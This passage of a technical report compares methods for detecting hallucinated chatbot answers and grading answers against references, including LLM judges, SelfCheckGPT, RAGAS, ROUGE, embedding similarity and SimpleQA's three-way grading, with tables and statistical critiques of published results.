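where K is the number of new answers. Suppose the museum's chatbot gives a closing time of 8 and three new answers all give 5. The three probabilities might be 0.90, 0.90 and 0.96, for a score of 0.92. If the chatbot invents a lunch hour instead, the new answers may not mention lunch at all. They would then contradict nothing, and the score would stay near zero. The method also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

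Chen and colleagues used three new answers and ran the method once with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and once with a small GPT-4 model. The table gives F1 for detecting hallucinated answers on TRIVIA+ and three older sets. Dolly is a small set of questions with answers from seven models.

| Method | HaluEval | RAGTruth, questions only | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
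| Judge, few-shot | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| Judge, optimised prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.645 | 0.670 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.664 | 0.614 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | – | 0.663 |
| Always "hallucinated" | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The last row is a calculation. A grader that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). On TRIVIA+ that is 0.70/1.35, or 0.52. On Dolly, where 44.5% of the answers are hallucinated, it is 0.62, and the direct judge's 0.651 is hardly better. (For RAGTruth, the published precision, recall and accuracy imply a base rate of about 18% in the test data.)

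The direct judge has the highest score on TRIVIA+, but the lead is too small to mean much. The test set has 645 answers, so the judge's F1 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.045. The researchers also chose the cut-offs for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model on the test answers themselves, which inflates both their scores. SelfCheckGPT with Claude has a higher AUROC than the judge (0.795 against 0.766), but the judge's yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties, and SelfCheckGPT's balanced accuracy is only about 0.75 at its chosen cut-off. A developer with no labelled data could therefore do about as well with a plain prompt as with a model fine-tuned on this dataset.

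Most of the hallucinations in TRIVIA+ contradict the context. The published detection rates are consistent with a test set of 197 answers that contradict the context and 27 that only add information to it. The judge caught 83% of the contradictions and 74% of the additions, while SelfCheckGPT with the GPT model caught 87% and 59%. With only 27 additions, SelfCheckGPT's gap is statistically significant but the judge's is not. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions, so it would be expected to miss more of the additions.

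### Longer documents

Every grader had a lower F1 on contexts of more than 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000, and Chen and colleagues conclude that all of them degrade sharply. But the base rate also falls with length, from 40.0% to 27.8%, and this alone lowers F1. The last column of the table estimates how far F1 would fall if each grader kept its overall recall and false-alarm rate and only the base rate changed.

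| Method | Under 1,000 | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 | Fall, short to long | Fall expected from the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Judge, few-shot | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Judge, optimised prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
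| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The base rate accounts for the direct judge's entire fall, so there is no sign here that Claude 3.5 Sonnet became worse at recognizing hallucinations as the documents got longer. The fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT with Claude fell more than twice as much as the base rate explains. For the fine-tuned model, one reason may be that the researchers left the longest 16% of examples out of its training data.

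These estimates are rough, since the test set has only about 200 answers with long contexts. Contexts count as "long" from two or three pages, and the longest, at perhaps 20,000 tokens, is shorter than the longest articles on Vectara's current leaderboard. A judge might still do poorly on a 300-page contract. Some methods fail on some contexts even in TRIVIA+. On a graphics card with 95 gigabytes of memory, ReDeEP, which reads a model's internal activations, ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the answers.

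### Natural and artificial errors

The fine-tuned model's F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval is far above any score in the other columns. The false answers that ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval evidently have a style that a classifier can learn. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested this with a baseline that uses only the surface text and does not check facts. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 on 500 HaluEval answers. The same paper describes HaluBench as made of freely generated answers, although two thirds of HaluBench's items come from HaluEval.

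F1 exaggerates the difference between artificial and natural errors for the direct judge, because half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated and only 18% of the RAGTruth ones are. AUROC does not depend on the base rate:

| Method | HaluEval (artificial) | RAGTruth, questions only (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |
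| Direct judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

The judge did about equally well on HaluEval and RAGTruth. Artificial errors mainly inflated the scores of SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model, which could learn the errors' style. On RAGTruth, SelfCheckGPT performed close to chance and flagged about four in five answers at its chosen cut-off. These results suggest that the artificial errors in HaluBench distort its comparison of RAGAS with untrained judges less than they distort results for trained graders.

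*Mycelium* (2026), a review of detection benchmarks, distinguishes natural errors from "semi-natural" ones, which models make under conditions that researchers arranged or selected to produce more errors. By this definition TRIVIA+ is semi-natural, because its creators picked questions on which the commercial model seemed likely to fail. They checked whether this had made the errors easier to detect, and found that AUROC differed by at most about 0.05 between answers with almost no overlap with the reference and those with slightly more.

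Researchers still build benchmarks with artificial errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), published in November, explains that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label, while an inserted error comes with its exact location. Knowing the location helps test whether a grader can point to the faulty words, but inserted errors don't necessarily resemble the ones a chatbot makes.

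### Test labels made by a model

Some researchers have a language model label the test answers to avoid paying annotators. Chen and colleagues measured how this affects the results by having a judge label TRIVIA+ and scoring the other graders against its labels.

| Grader | F1 against the model's labels | F1 against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, few-shot | 0.929 | 0.692 |
| Judge, optimised prompt | 0.912 | 0.670 |
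| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.763 | 0.675 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.708 | 0.663 |

The labelling judge used the same prompt as the direct judge and was probably the same model, since each agreed with the human labels on 74.9% of answers. The few-shot judge differs from the direct judge only by three examples, so its score of 0.929 mostly measures how consistent one judge is with itself.

According to the published accuracies, the labelling judge was wrong on 25.1% of answers when measured against the human labels, the few-shot judge was wrong on 26.2%, and the two disagreed on 7%. Exactly one judge was wrong wherever they disagreed, so both were wrong on (25.1 + 26.2 − 7) / 2, or about 22% of the answers. About 85% of the few-shot judge's mistakes were therefore also in the labelling judge's labels, so they were counted as correct.

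The bias also changes the comparison between methods. The gap between the few-shot judge and the fine-tuned model is 0.03 against human labels, which could be chance, but 0.22 against the model-generated labels. RAGBench has the same problem when the comparison includes a GPT-4 judge, because its labels also come from GPT-4.

Human labelling mistakes lower the judge's score less than random ones. The few-shot judge's F1 fell to 0.613 when the researchers changed 15% of the test labels at random, but only to 0.682 when they replaced the same share with labels from annotators who had disagreed with the majority. A likely reason is that people err on hard cases, where the judge often errs too, so some of its wrong verdicts match the wrong labels.

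### The wording of the judge's prompt

Direct judges also use hand-written prompts, so the objection to RAGAS as a hand-written recipe applies to them too. Chen and colleagues credit part of their judge's success to careful work on its prompt, but the optimised prompt did worse than the original on all three sets of natural errors. It did much worse on RAGTruth, where it made the judge stricter, flagging nearly half of the answers instead of a third. Recall rose from 0.856 to 0.963, but precision fell from 0.482 to 0.373. A developer who adopted the new prompt without checking it against labelled answers would have got a worse judge for most purposes.

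Smaller changes to the prompt matter less. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same question in two wordings, for instance whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". They also repeated each prompt unchanged, because a judge's verdict can change by chance. On true-or-false verdicts about 250 statements, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points more than repetition did. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict 99.0% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 96.0% when it was reworded. For Magistral Small, a weaker model, the figures were 94.4% and 80.4%.

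Ratings were much less stable. When the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 18 points. Neither task tests groundedness, but Cleanlab's direct judge in 2024 also used a scale from 1 to 5, and small differences between such judges may come from the wording of their prompts.

In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) report what seems to be a much larger effect. They tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of words. On 300 answers to RAGTruth tasks, a general question about hallucination gave an AUROC of 0.788, and a targeted question raised it to 0.880. They chose the targeted question using one half of the answers and scored it on the other, so the gain is not just a result of picking the best of many tries.

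But GPT-4o had labelled this test, using the targeted question as its prompt for judging faithfulness. Jev may have improved largely by applying GPT-4o's rule, whether or not that rule finds more hallucinations. The labels also had errors. One answer added that an event "killed 224 people", a figure missing from the source. Jev flagged the answer, but GPT-4o had passed it, so the test counted Jev as wrong.

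On three other tests, where the labels came from human judgments, the best general question was within 0.03 of the best targeted one. Across 36 benchmarks for many kinds of misbehavior, the median gain from targeted wording was 0.006. Guo and colleagues conclude that wording matters little if the judge returns a probability. A prompt that makes the judge too strict does more damage when the judge returns only yes or no, because there is no cut-off to adjust afterwards.

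### Does splitting the answer still help?

RT4CHART, the decompose-and-verify pipeline that Yu and colleagues published in March 2026, was designed for contexts with dozens of sentences. Their example has a context of four sentences about a free trial:

- Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension.
- Only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity.
- The trial lasts 14 days.
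- Users who qualify may request one extension of seven days.

A chatbot's answer includes the claims that the trial lasts 14 days, that identity verification is not required, that verified new users can get one seven-day extension, and that the trial includes priority email support.

The pipeline first compares each claim with short overlapping stretches of the context, here two sentences at a time. A contradiction in any stretch outweighs support in another, and if no stretch supports or contradicts the claim, it counts as "not in context". The 14-day claim passes and the verification claim fails. The first check finds no support for the extension claim, because the evidence is spread over three sentences that never appear together in one stretch. The second check uses the whole context and corrects this. The email claim has no support anywhere, so it fails both checks.

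On the 408 relabelled RAGTruth answers, the pipeline's F1 was 0.049 higher than a single direct prompt's on the same model. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to splitting and local checking. That is true for locating the faulty words, where the pipeline scored 0.404 and the direct prompt 0.081. But for judging the whole answer, most of the gain seems to have come from the second check, which compares the claims again with the whole context. Without it, the pipeline's F1 was 0.740, only 0.013 above the direct prompt, and three repeated runs of the full pipeline varied by about that much. The second check added the other 0.036.

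Cutting the context into smaller pieces also made detection worse. On the larger relabelled set, F1 fell from between 0.83 and 0.84 with 25-sentence pieces to between 0.74 and 0.78 with 15-sentence pieces, mainly because of extra false alarms. Neither set tests long documents. The contexts for RAGTruth's questions have a median length of 1,200 characters, so a 25-sentence piece probably covers most of them completely.

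On the larger set of 2,675 answers, the baselines were two trained graders (Vectara's HHEM and Lettuce, which marks unsupported words) and two methods based on consistency (SelfCheckGPT and MetaQA). The baselines did not include RAGAS. Readers need the base rate to interpret the F1 scores. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 943 hallucinated answers among 2,700 under RAGTruth's original labels. Yu and colleagues found about 1.68 times as many, which puts the base rate near 59%. The last column and the "always" row use this estimate.

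| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 | 78% |
| RT4CHART, GLM-4.7 | 0.663 | 0.992 | 0.795 | 64% |
| Always "hallucinated" | 0.59 | 1.000 | 0.74 | 50% |
| HHEM | 0.894 | 0.608 | 0.724 | 75% |
| Lettuce | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.681 | 73% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.286 | 58% |
| MetaQA | 0.853 | 0.102 | 0.182 | 54% |

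None of the baselines has a higher F1 than a grader that flags every answer. HHEM's balanced accuracy is only about three points below the pipeline's, and HHEM needs no calls to a large model. With GLM-4.7, the pipeline flagged about seven in ten of the grounded answers, because it flags an answer if it wrongly rejects even one claim.

The labels may also favor the pipeline. A language model first flagged answers where it disagreed with the original annotators, and two of the paper's authors reviewed only those 1,546 cases. The other 42% of the data kept its original labels because the model agreed with them. The researchers checked 70 of these and found at most one error, so the remaining mistakes are probably few, but any that GPT-4o mini also makes would count in the pipeline's favor.

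Many of the hallucinations that the original annotators missed are tiny. In one, the source says that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and five crew, but the answer says "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another, a plaintiff named Joe Doe becomes John Doe. Splitting an answer into claims should help catch such details, and it did help with answers that contradict the source. The pipeline detected these answers with an F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.33 for a direct prompt on the same model, though it still missed 59% of them. It costs about one cent per answer, so a developer could run it on a few thousand test questions for less than $50.

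## Grading answers against a reference: word overlap, embedding similarity and LLM graders

A groundedness grader given only the museum's old web page should pass "It closes at 5", even though the museum now closes at 6. To catch that error, a developer needs a reference answer with the correct closing time and a way to compare the chatbot's answer with it.

### Word overlap

Exact match is the strictest method. An answer scores 1 if it is identical to an accepted reference answer, apart from capitalization, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit by combining precision, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. ROUGE-L works the same way but counts only the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

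The table scores three answers against the reference "The museum closes at 6 on Saturdays".

| Answer | Right? | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Doors shut at 6 pm" | yes | 0 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| "6 pm" | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| "The museum closes at 5 on Saturdays" | no | 0 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

With its article removed, the wrong answer has six words, five of which occur in the reference, so its token F1 is 5/6. Token F1 gives the hour the same weight as "on", although the hour is the only word that answers the question. Exact match gives the wrong answer no credit, but it also rejects both right answers.

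Researchers often count an answer as incorrect if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. If the reference is a single word, an answer of n words that contains it scores 2/(n + 1), so a correct answer of six or more words fails. *The Illusion of Progress* gives a typical example, in which the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". A 12-word answer that names Jane Austen and gives the right year scores 0.15 and fails. In another example, the answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and passes, although the reference is "24 episodes".

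### Embedding similarity

Embedding similarity handles paraphrase better than word overlap does, but it mostly reflects a text's topic. It can therefore still score the answer with the wrong hour above "Doors shut at 6 pm", which mentions neither a museum nor a Saturday.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared model-written descriptions of people with reference descriptions on a large scale. When an LLM judge decided that the model had recognized the person, the average similarity was 0.88. When the judge decided that the model hadn't recognized the person but had answered anyway, the average was still 0.80. The two groups overlapped so much that no similarity threshold could separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist scores as similar to the real one if it names the right subfield.

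Buggy code is a closer match to an answer with the wrong hour, because a small change can break a program that otherwise looks the same. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) used embeddings to compare descriptions of programming tasks with correct code and with copies containing automatically inserted bugs. The correct code scored below at least one buggy copy for 66.8% of the tasks with Google's Gemini Embedding 2, and for 78.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. When a task had several buggy copies, one of them would often score highest by chance, so these figures don't show that the embeddings favor buggy code, but they do suggest that the embeddings barely distinguish it from correct code.

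A developer who wants a yes or no also has to choose a threshold, and one that works for one embedding model may be useless for another. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), six models ranked 1,379 pairs of sentences about equally well, but a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and over 82% with two others. Even a threshold tuned on labelled data can still make many errors. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) found that the best threshold for hypotheses a model had extracted from scientific papers was 0.89, which gave an F1 of only 0.72 against hand labels.

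These measures are still in use. *Assessing Reliability of BERT-Based Models on Question Answering Tasks* (August 2026) relies on cosine similarity and F1 as its main measures of whether a model answered correctly.

### RAGAS answer correctness

RAGAS's answer correctness metric combines embedding similarity with a comparison of statements. The statements fall into three groups: those in both the answer and the reference (TP), those only in the answer (FP), and those only in the reference (FN). The score is

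F = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN))

answer correctness = w₁ × F + w₂ × similarity

Ragas' *Metrics*, a reference page for an older version, gives default weights of 0.75 for the statements and 0.25 for the similarity. Evalite's *Answer Correctness* lists the same defaults for a similar scorer in another package. Ragas' *Answer Correctness*, the documentation page for the current version, does not list the default weights.

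In the documentation's example, the reference is that Einstein was born in Germany in 1879, and the answer is that he was born in Spain in 1879. The year is a true positive, Spain is a false positive and Germany is a false negative, so F is 0.5. If the similarity were 0.95, the score would be 0.61, which is rather high for an answer with the wrong country.

The next table applies the older default weights to some imaginary museum answers. The similarities are assumptions.

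| Answer | TP | FP | FN | F | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One statement, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Five statements, one wrong | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Twenty statements, one wrong | 19 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Five right, plus three true facts missing from the reference | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Two right, with three others left out | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

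The package lets users set a threshold that turns the score into a pass or fail. A threshold of 0.85 would reject the five-statement answer with one error, but it would also reject the last two answers, which contain no errors. It would pass the twenty-statement answer, which scores at least as high as a flawless answer in the documentation that gets 0.95 because it has "Jan 15" where the reference has "January 15". At a threshold of 0.5, an answer with three of its five statements wrong could still pass, with a score of 0.54.

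So no single threshold works for answers of different lengths. The metric does best on one-statement answers, where F is either 0 or 1 and the similarity hardly matters. The similarity term adds about 0.24 both to a right answer and to a near copy that gives the wrong hour. A developer can remove the term by setting its weight to zero. The groups are more useful than the score because a wrong statement usually produces both an FP and an FN, whereas a harmless addition produces only an FP.

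Ragas also offers Answer Accuracy, a judge that rates the answer directly against the reference. Like the package's Response Groundedness judge, which compares the answer with the context instead, it averages two ratings from different prompts. Each rating can be 0, 2 or 4, which Ragas rescales to 0, 0.5 or 1. If both ratings were 2, the five-statement answer would score 0.5 instead of 0.84.

A metric may perform differently on different kinds of answers. Of the RAGAS metrics Ru and colleagues tested, embedding similarity to a reference best matched people's preferences, even though it is poor at catching a wrong number. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) compares metrics from RAGAS and three other packages with human scores on questions about business data, and warns that it is hard to predict how well a given metric will suit a dataset.

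### Three-way grading in SimpleQA

An LLM grader can read the question, the reference and the answer together and decide whether the answer is right. The best-known example comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used a prompted ChatGPT model to give each answer one of three grades:

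- Correct: the answer fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
- Incorrect: the answer contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge.
- Not attempted: the answer doesn't fully give the reference answer, but doesn't contradict it either.

One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" counts as incorrect, and so does an answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

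The third grade matters because a museum chatbot that admits it doesn't know the closing time does less harm than one that makes up a time. Exact match gives both replies 0. SimpleQA's main score gives some credit for declining to answer. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. But Wei and colleagues point out that this score can still reward guessing, and they suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead.

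The choice of scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and declined the rest. GPT-4o has the higher harmonic mean, at 38.4 to 35.0. But if each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, Claude would rank higher, with −7.2 points per 100 questions to GPT-4o's −22.6.

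Wei and colleagues did not formally study how accurate their grader was, but they read 100 answers with each of its three grades and disagreed with two of the 300 grades. In another check, a human trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect. The researchers found that 15 of those 56 were right. The grader had rejected under 2% of the right answers, but because nearly all of the trainer's answers were right, these mistakes made up more than a quarter of the "incorrect" grades. A developer who used such a grader on a very accurate chatbot would have the same problem.

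Later researchers have kept the three grades but sometimes changed their definitions. *Cortex* (October 2026) counts an answer as incorrect if it is incomplete or if it adds a false claim to the right answer. The same incomplete answer can therefore get different grades in two papers that both use three-way grading.

### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) published *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions with a revised grading prompt. To find where the old grader was unreliable, they had it grade each answer ten times at a setting that makes its output more random, then read the answers whose grades varied most. Many of these gave an approximate number, added information to a correct answer, or hedged.

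The old prompt required a number to match the reference to its last significant figure, but the new references state an acceptable range. For example, the reference for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and the grader now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, including 8,333, which it would previously have marked incorrect. Of the 201 numerical references the researchers classified, 89, mostly small counts, still require an exact match. Medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1%, and very large ones about 5%.

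This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Most people would probably accept the UN figure. But one question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the new range spans more than 200,000 visitors.

The grader must now ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference. An answer that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted. This stops a model from getting credit by listing every plausible answer.

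Ignoring the extra information makes grades more consistent, but it also means this prompt can pass a RAG system's answer that contains invented details. Suppose the reference answer for a museum's closing time is "6", and the chatbot replies that the museum closes at 6 and that its café serves lunch until 3. Under these rules the answer is correct, even if the chatbot invented the lunch hour. A developer who wants to catch such errors also needs a groundedness check.

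### Comparisons with human graders

LLM graders became popular partly because exact match was unreliable once models started to answer in full sentences. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected answers from 12 systems to 301 real search questions. Two people judged whether each answer was right, with the help of a search engine, and a third settled disagreements.

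For four of the systems, the table shows the percentage of answers that each method accepted (or, for token F1, the average score). BEM is a small model trained to recognize equivalent answers. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is both a system being tested and a grader.

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | BEM | InstructGPT as grader | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6 | 27.5 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
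| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| Kendall's tau with humans, all 12 systems | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.75 | – |

Exact match ranked the two versions of InstructGPT last, while the human graders ranked one of them first. Examples in the prompt led InstructGPT to answer briefly, which nearly tripled its exact-match score but raised its accuracy by only about four points. About half of the correct answers that exact match rejected had the same meaning as the reference but different wording. Others were either more precise or less precise than the reference, such as "1960" when the reference gave a full date.

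The LLM grader's mistakes were more worrying. Without examples in its prompt, InstructGPT gave 86 wrong answers, 47 of which contained details that the researchers couldn't trace to any source. The InstructGPT grader accepted 30 of those 47, so it ranked this version of InstructGPT above all the other systems. GPT-4, used as the grader, accepted nine. Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that nothing could yet replace human graders, but GPT-4 already made fewer of these mistakes, and graders have improved a great deal since.

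Word matching sometimes ranks systems in the same order as human graders. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared word matching with human grades for five systems on two datasets. Word matching ranked all five systems as people did on TriviaQA, but it put three of the ten pairs of systems in the wrong order on Natural Questions.

### How ROUGE flattered hallucination detectors

A poor correctness measure does more damage when researchers use it to label the answers in a test of other graders. Many papers on hallucination detectors have used ROUGE this way, labelling an answer hallucinated if its overlap with the reference was too low. These papers count any wrong answer as a hallucination, even one that a context supports. *The Illusion of Progress* repeated such tests with labels from a GPT-4o mini judge that saw the reference, and compared the results with those from ROUGE labels.

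The answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The detectors have no access to the reference. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and the two entropy methods measure its uncertainty over several answers to the same question. The other three use the model's internal activations. The figures are AUROCs averaged over three datasets, with no examples in the prompt.

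| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
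| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length was the best detector for both models. Long answers get low ROUGE scores whether they are right or wrong, so a detector could do well in these tests just by responding to length. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was above 0.8 for both models. When the labels changed, Eigenscore lost much of its apparent performance, and semantic entropy lost less.

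The paper's abstract mentions drops of up to 45.9%. That figure is for perplexity with Mistral on one dataset, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The researchers divided the difference by the lower score, but relative to the original score the drop is 31%. Measured from chance, which is 0.5, the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Three of the detectors improved slightly on Llama's answers.

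ROUGE also gave a much lower estimate of Mistral's accuracy than the judge did. On Natural Questions, ROUGE rated 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while the judge rated 39.0% correct. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the gap narrowed to 20.9% against 35.8%.

Part of the problem is the threshold of 0.3 rather than ROUGE itself. Without a threshold, ROUGE scores agreed fairly well with the judge's labels, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, did worse, at 0.77 and 0.73.

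The new labels can be trusted only if the judge is right, and the evidence for that is weaker than it first appears. Three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers, and the judge matched them much better than ROUGE did. According to an appendix, the researchers chose answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed. If that were true of all 200, exactly one of the two methods would have flagged each hallucinated answer, and their recalls would add up to 1. The published recall is 0.957 for both, so either the sample included answers on which the two methods agreed, or the table has an error. The finding about answer length doesn't depend on this study, because it follows from how ROUGE works.

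### Wrong, incomplete and ambiguous references

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong grade if the reference is wrong. In Kamalloo's data, the reference for the largest ethnic group in Mexico was "K'iche", when it should have been "Mestizos". The LLM graders did about as badly as exact match on questions with wrong references.

Each question in SimpleQA had to have a single answer that would not change over time, and two people had to arrive at that answer independently. Even so, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Some are ambiguous, for example asking for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. For another question, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. One question has two right answers, because an exhibition displayed John Lennon's painted Rolls-Royce in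 both 2014 and 2015.

Haas and colleagues found a higher rate when they checked 1,218 SimpleQA questions against other sources. They removed 145 (12%) because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. They had favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, which may explain much of the difference. A wrong reference makes correct answers look wrong, so selecting questions that models fail also tends to select bad references.

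A 3% error rate in the references hardly matters when the best models score 40%, but it matters much more for a system that can look things up. Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools answer nearly every question in their set correctly. If a RAG system scored 96% on a test with 3% faulty references, those references could account for three of every four apparent errors.

References are more often incomplete than wrong. In Kamalloo's data, for example, the reference for a former name of Beijing was "Peking", but "Jicheng" is also correct. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) counted the errors of a judge that was given only the references. Of 624 answers, the judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because a reference was incomplete. A developer can therefore usually trust the matches such a judge finds and reserve any manual checking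 for the answers it rejects.

Giving the judge retrieved facts along with the references also helps. The same paper examined 26 answers that the reference-based labels marked incorrect but human annotators considered right. These answers received average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 from judges that saw only the references, and 0.65 to 0.78 from judges that also saw retrieved facts.

A judge could use what it learned in training instead of a supplied reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a method in which the judge first answers the question itself and uses its own answer as the reference. This helped the judge spot wrong answers when its own answer was right, but made its grading worse when its own answer was wrong. A judge may also rely on its training without being asked to, even when it has a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies such failures and argues that an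 ideal judge should follow the reference it receives.

For the museum, following the reference is the safer rule only as long as somebody keeps the references up to date. A judge that relies on the old hours from its training data could reject "It closes at 6" even when the reference is correct. But if the developer wrote the reference before the museum changed its hours, a judge that follows it will reject the same correct answer and pass "It closes at 5".

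## Agreement between LLM judges and human graders

An LLM judge that relies on a correct reference can still misread it, or grade more harshly or leniently than a person would. To find such errors, some researchers write test cases with known correct grades, and others have people and models grade the same answers.

### Unit tests for graders

Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024), in *GroUSE*, wrote 144 tests for graders of answers based on supplied documents. There are nine questions, each in 16 versions with small changes to the documents or the answer. The tests cover seven ways an answer can fail:

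- It includes irrelevant information.
- It attempts a question that the documents can't answer.
- It omits relevant information from the documents.
- It wrongly claims that the documents contain no answer.
- It correctly declines to answer, then adds unrelated material.
- It reports a fact correctly but cites the wrong source or none.
- It distorts a fact or makes a claim that the documents don't support.

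Seven of the 16 versions have answers that deserve top marks. In two of those, the documents contain absurd information. If a museum's web page gave its opening time as 3 in the morning, an answer that repeated this should pass. A judge that rejected it would be relying on its own knowledge instead of the page.

One test question is about the relationship between Pluto and Neptune. The answer states that Pluto completes two orbits for every three of Neptune's, then adds a 1936 theory about Pluto's origin and a remark about Neptune's moon Triton. Some of this is irrelevant, but the documents support all of it, so the human annotators gave it a faithfulness score of 1. RAGAS, running on GPT-4, gave it 0.75, the score it would give if it judged one statement in four unsupported. A RAGAS score had to be within 0.2 of the annotators' average to pass, so this one failed.

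Muller and colleagues chart the pass rates for RAGAS and DeepEval and conclude that both do badly on many of the tests. But the tests allow a metric's score to differ from the annotators' by up to 0.2, which is too generous for detecting hallucinations. If one of an answer's ten facts is invented, the annotators' score is 0.9, and RAGAS could miss the invented fact, score the answer 1, and still pass.

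The researchers also built their own judge, which uses up to four prompts per answer and shows the model a good answer next to the one being graded. The table gives the percentage of tests passed. The last column averages six measures, including whether the judge recognized that a question had no answer in the documents.

| Grader | Faithfulness | Completeness | All six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
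| People | 95.5 | 92.4 | 96.2 |
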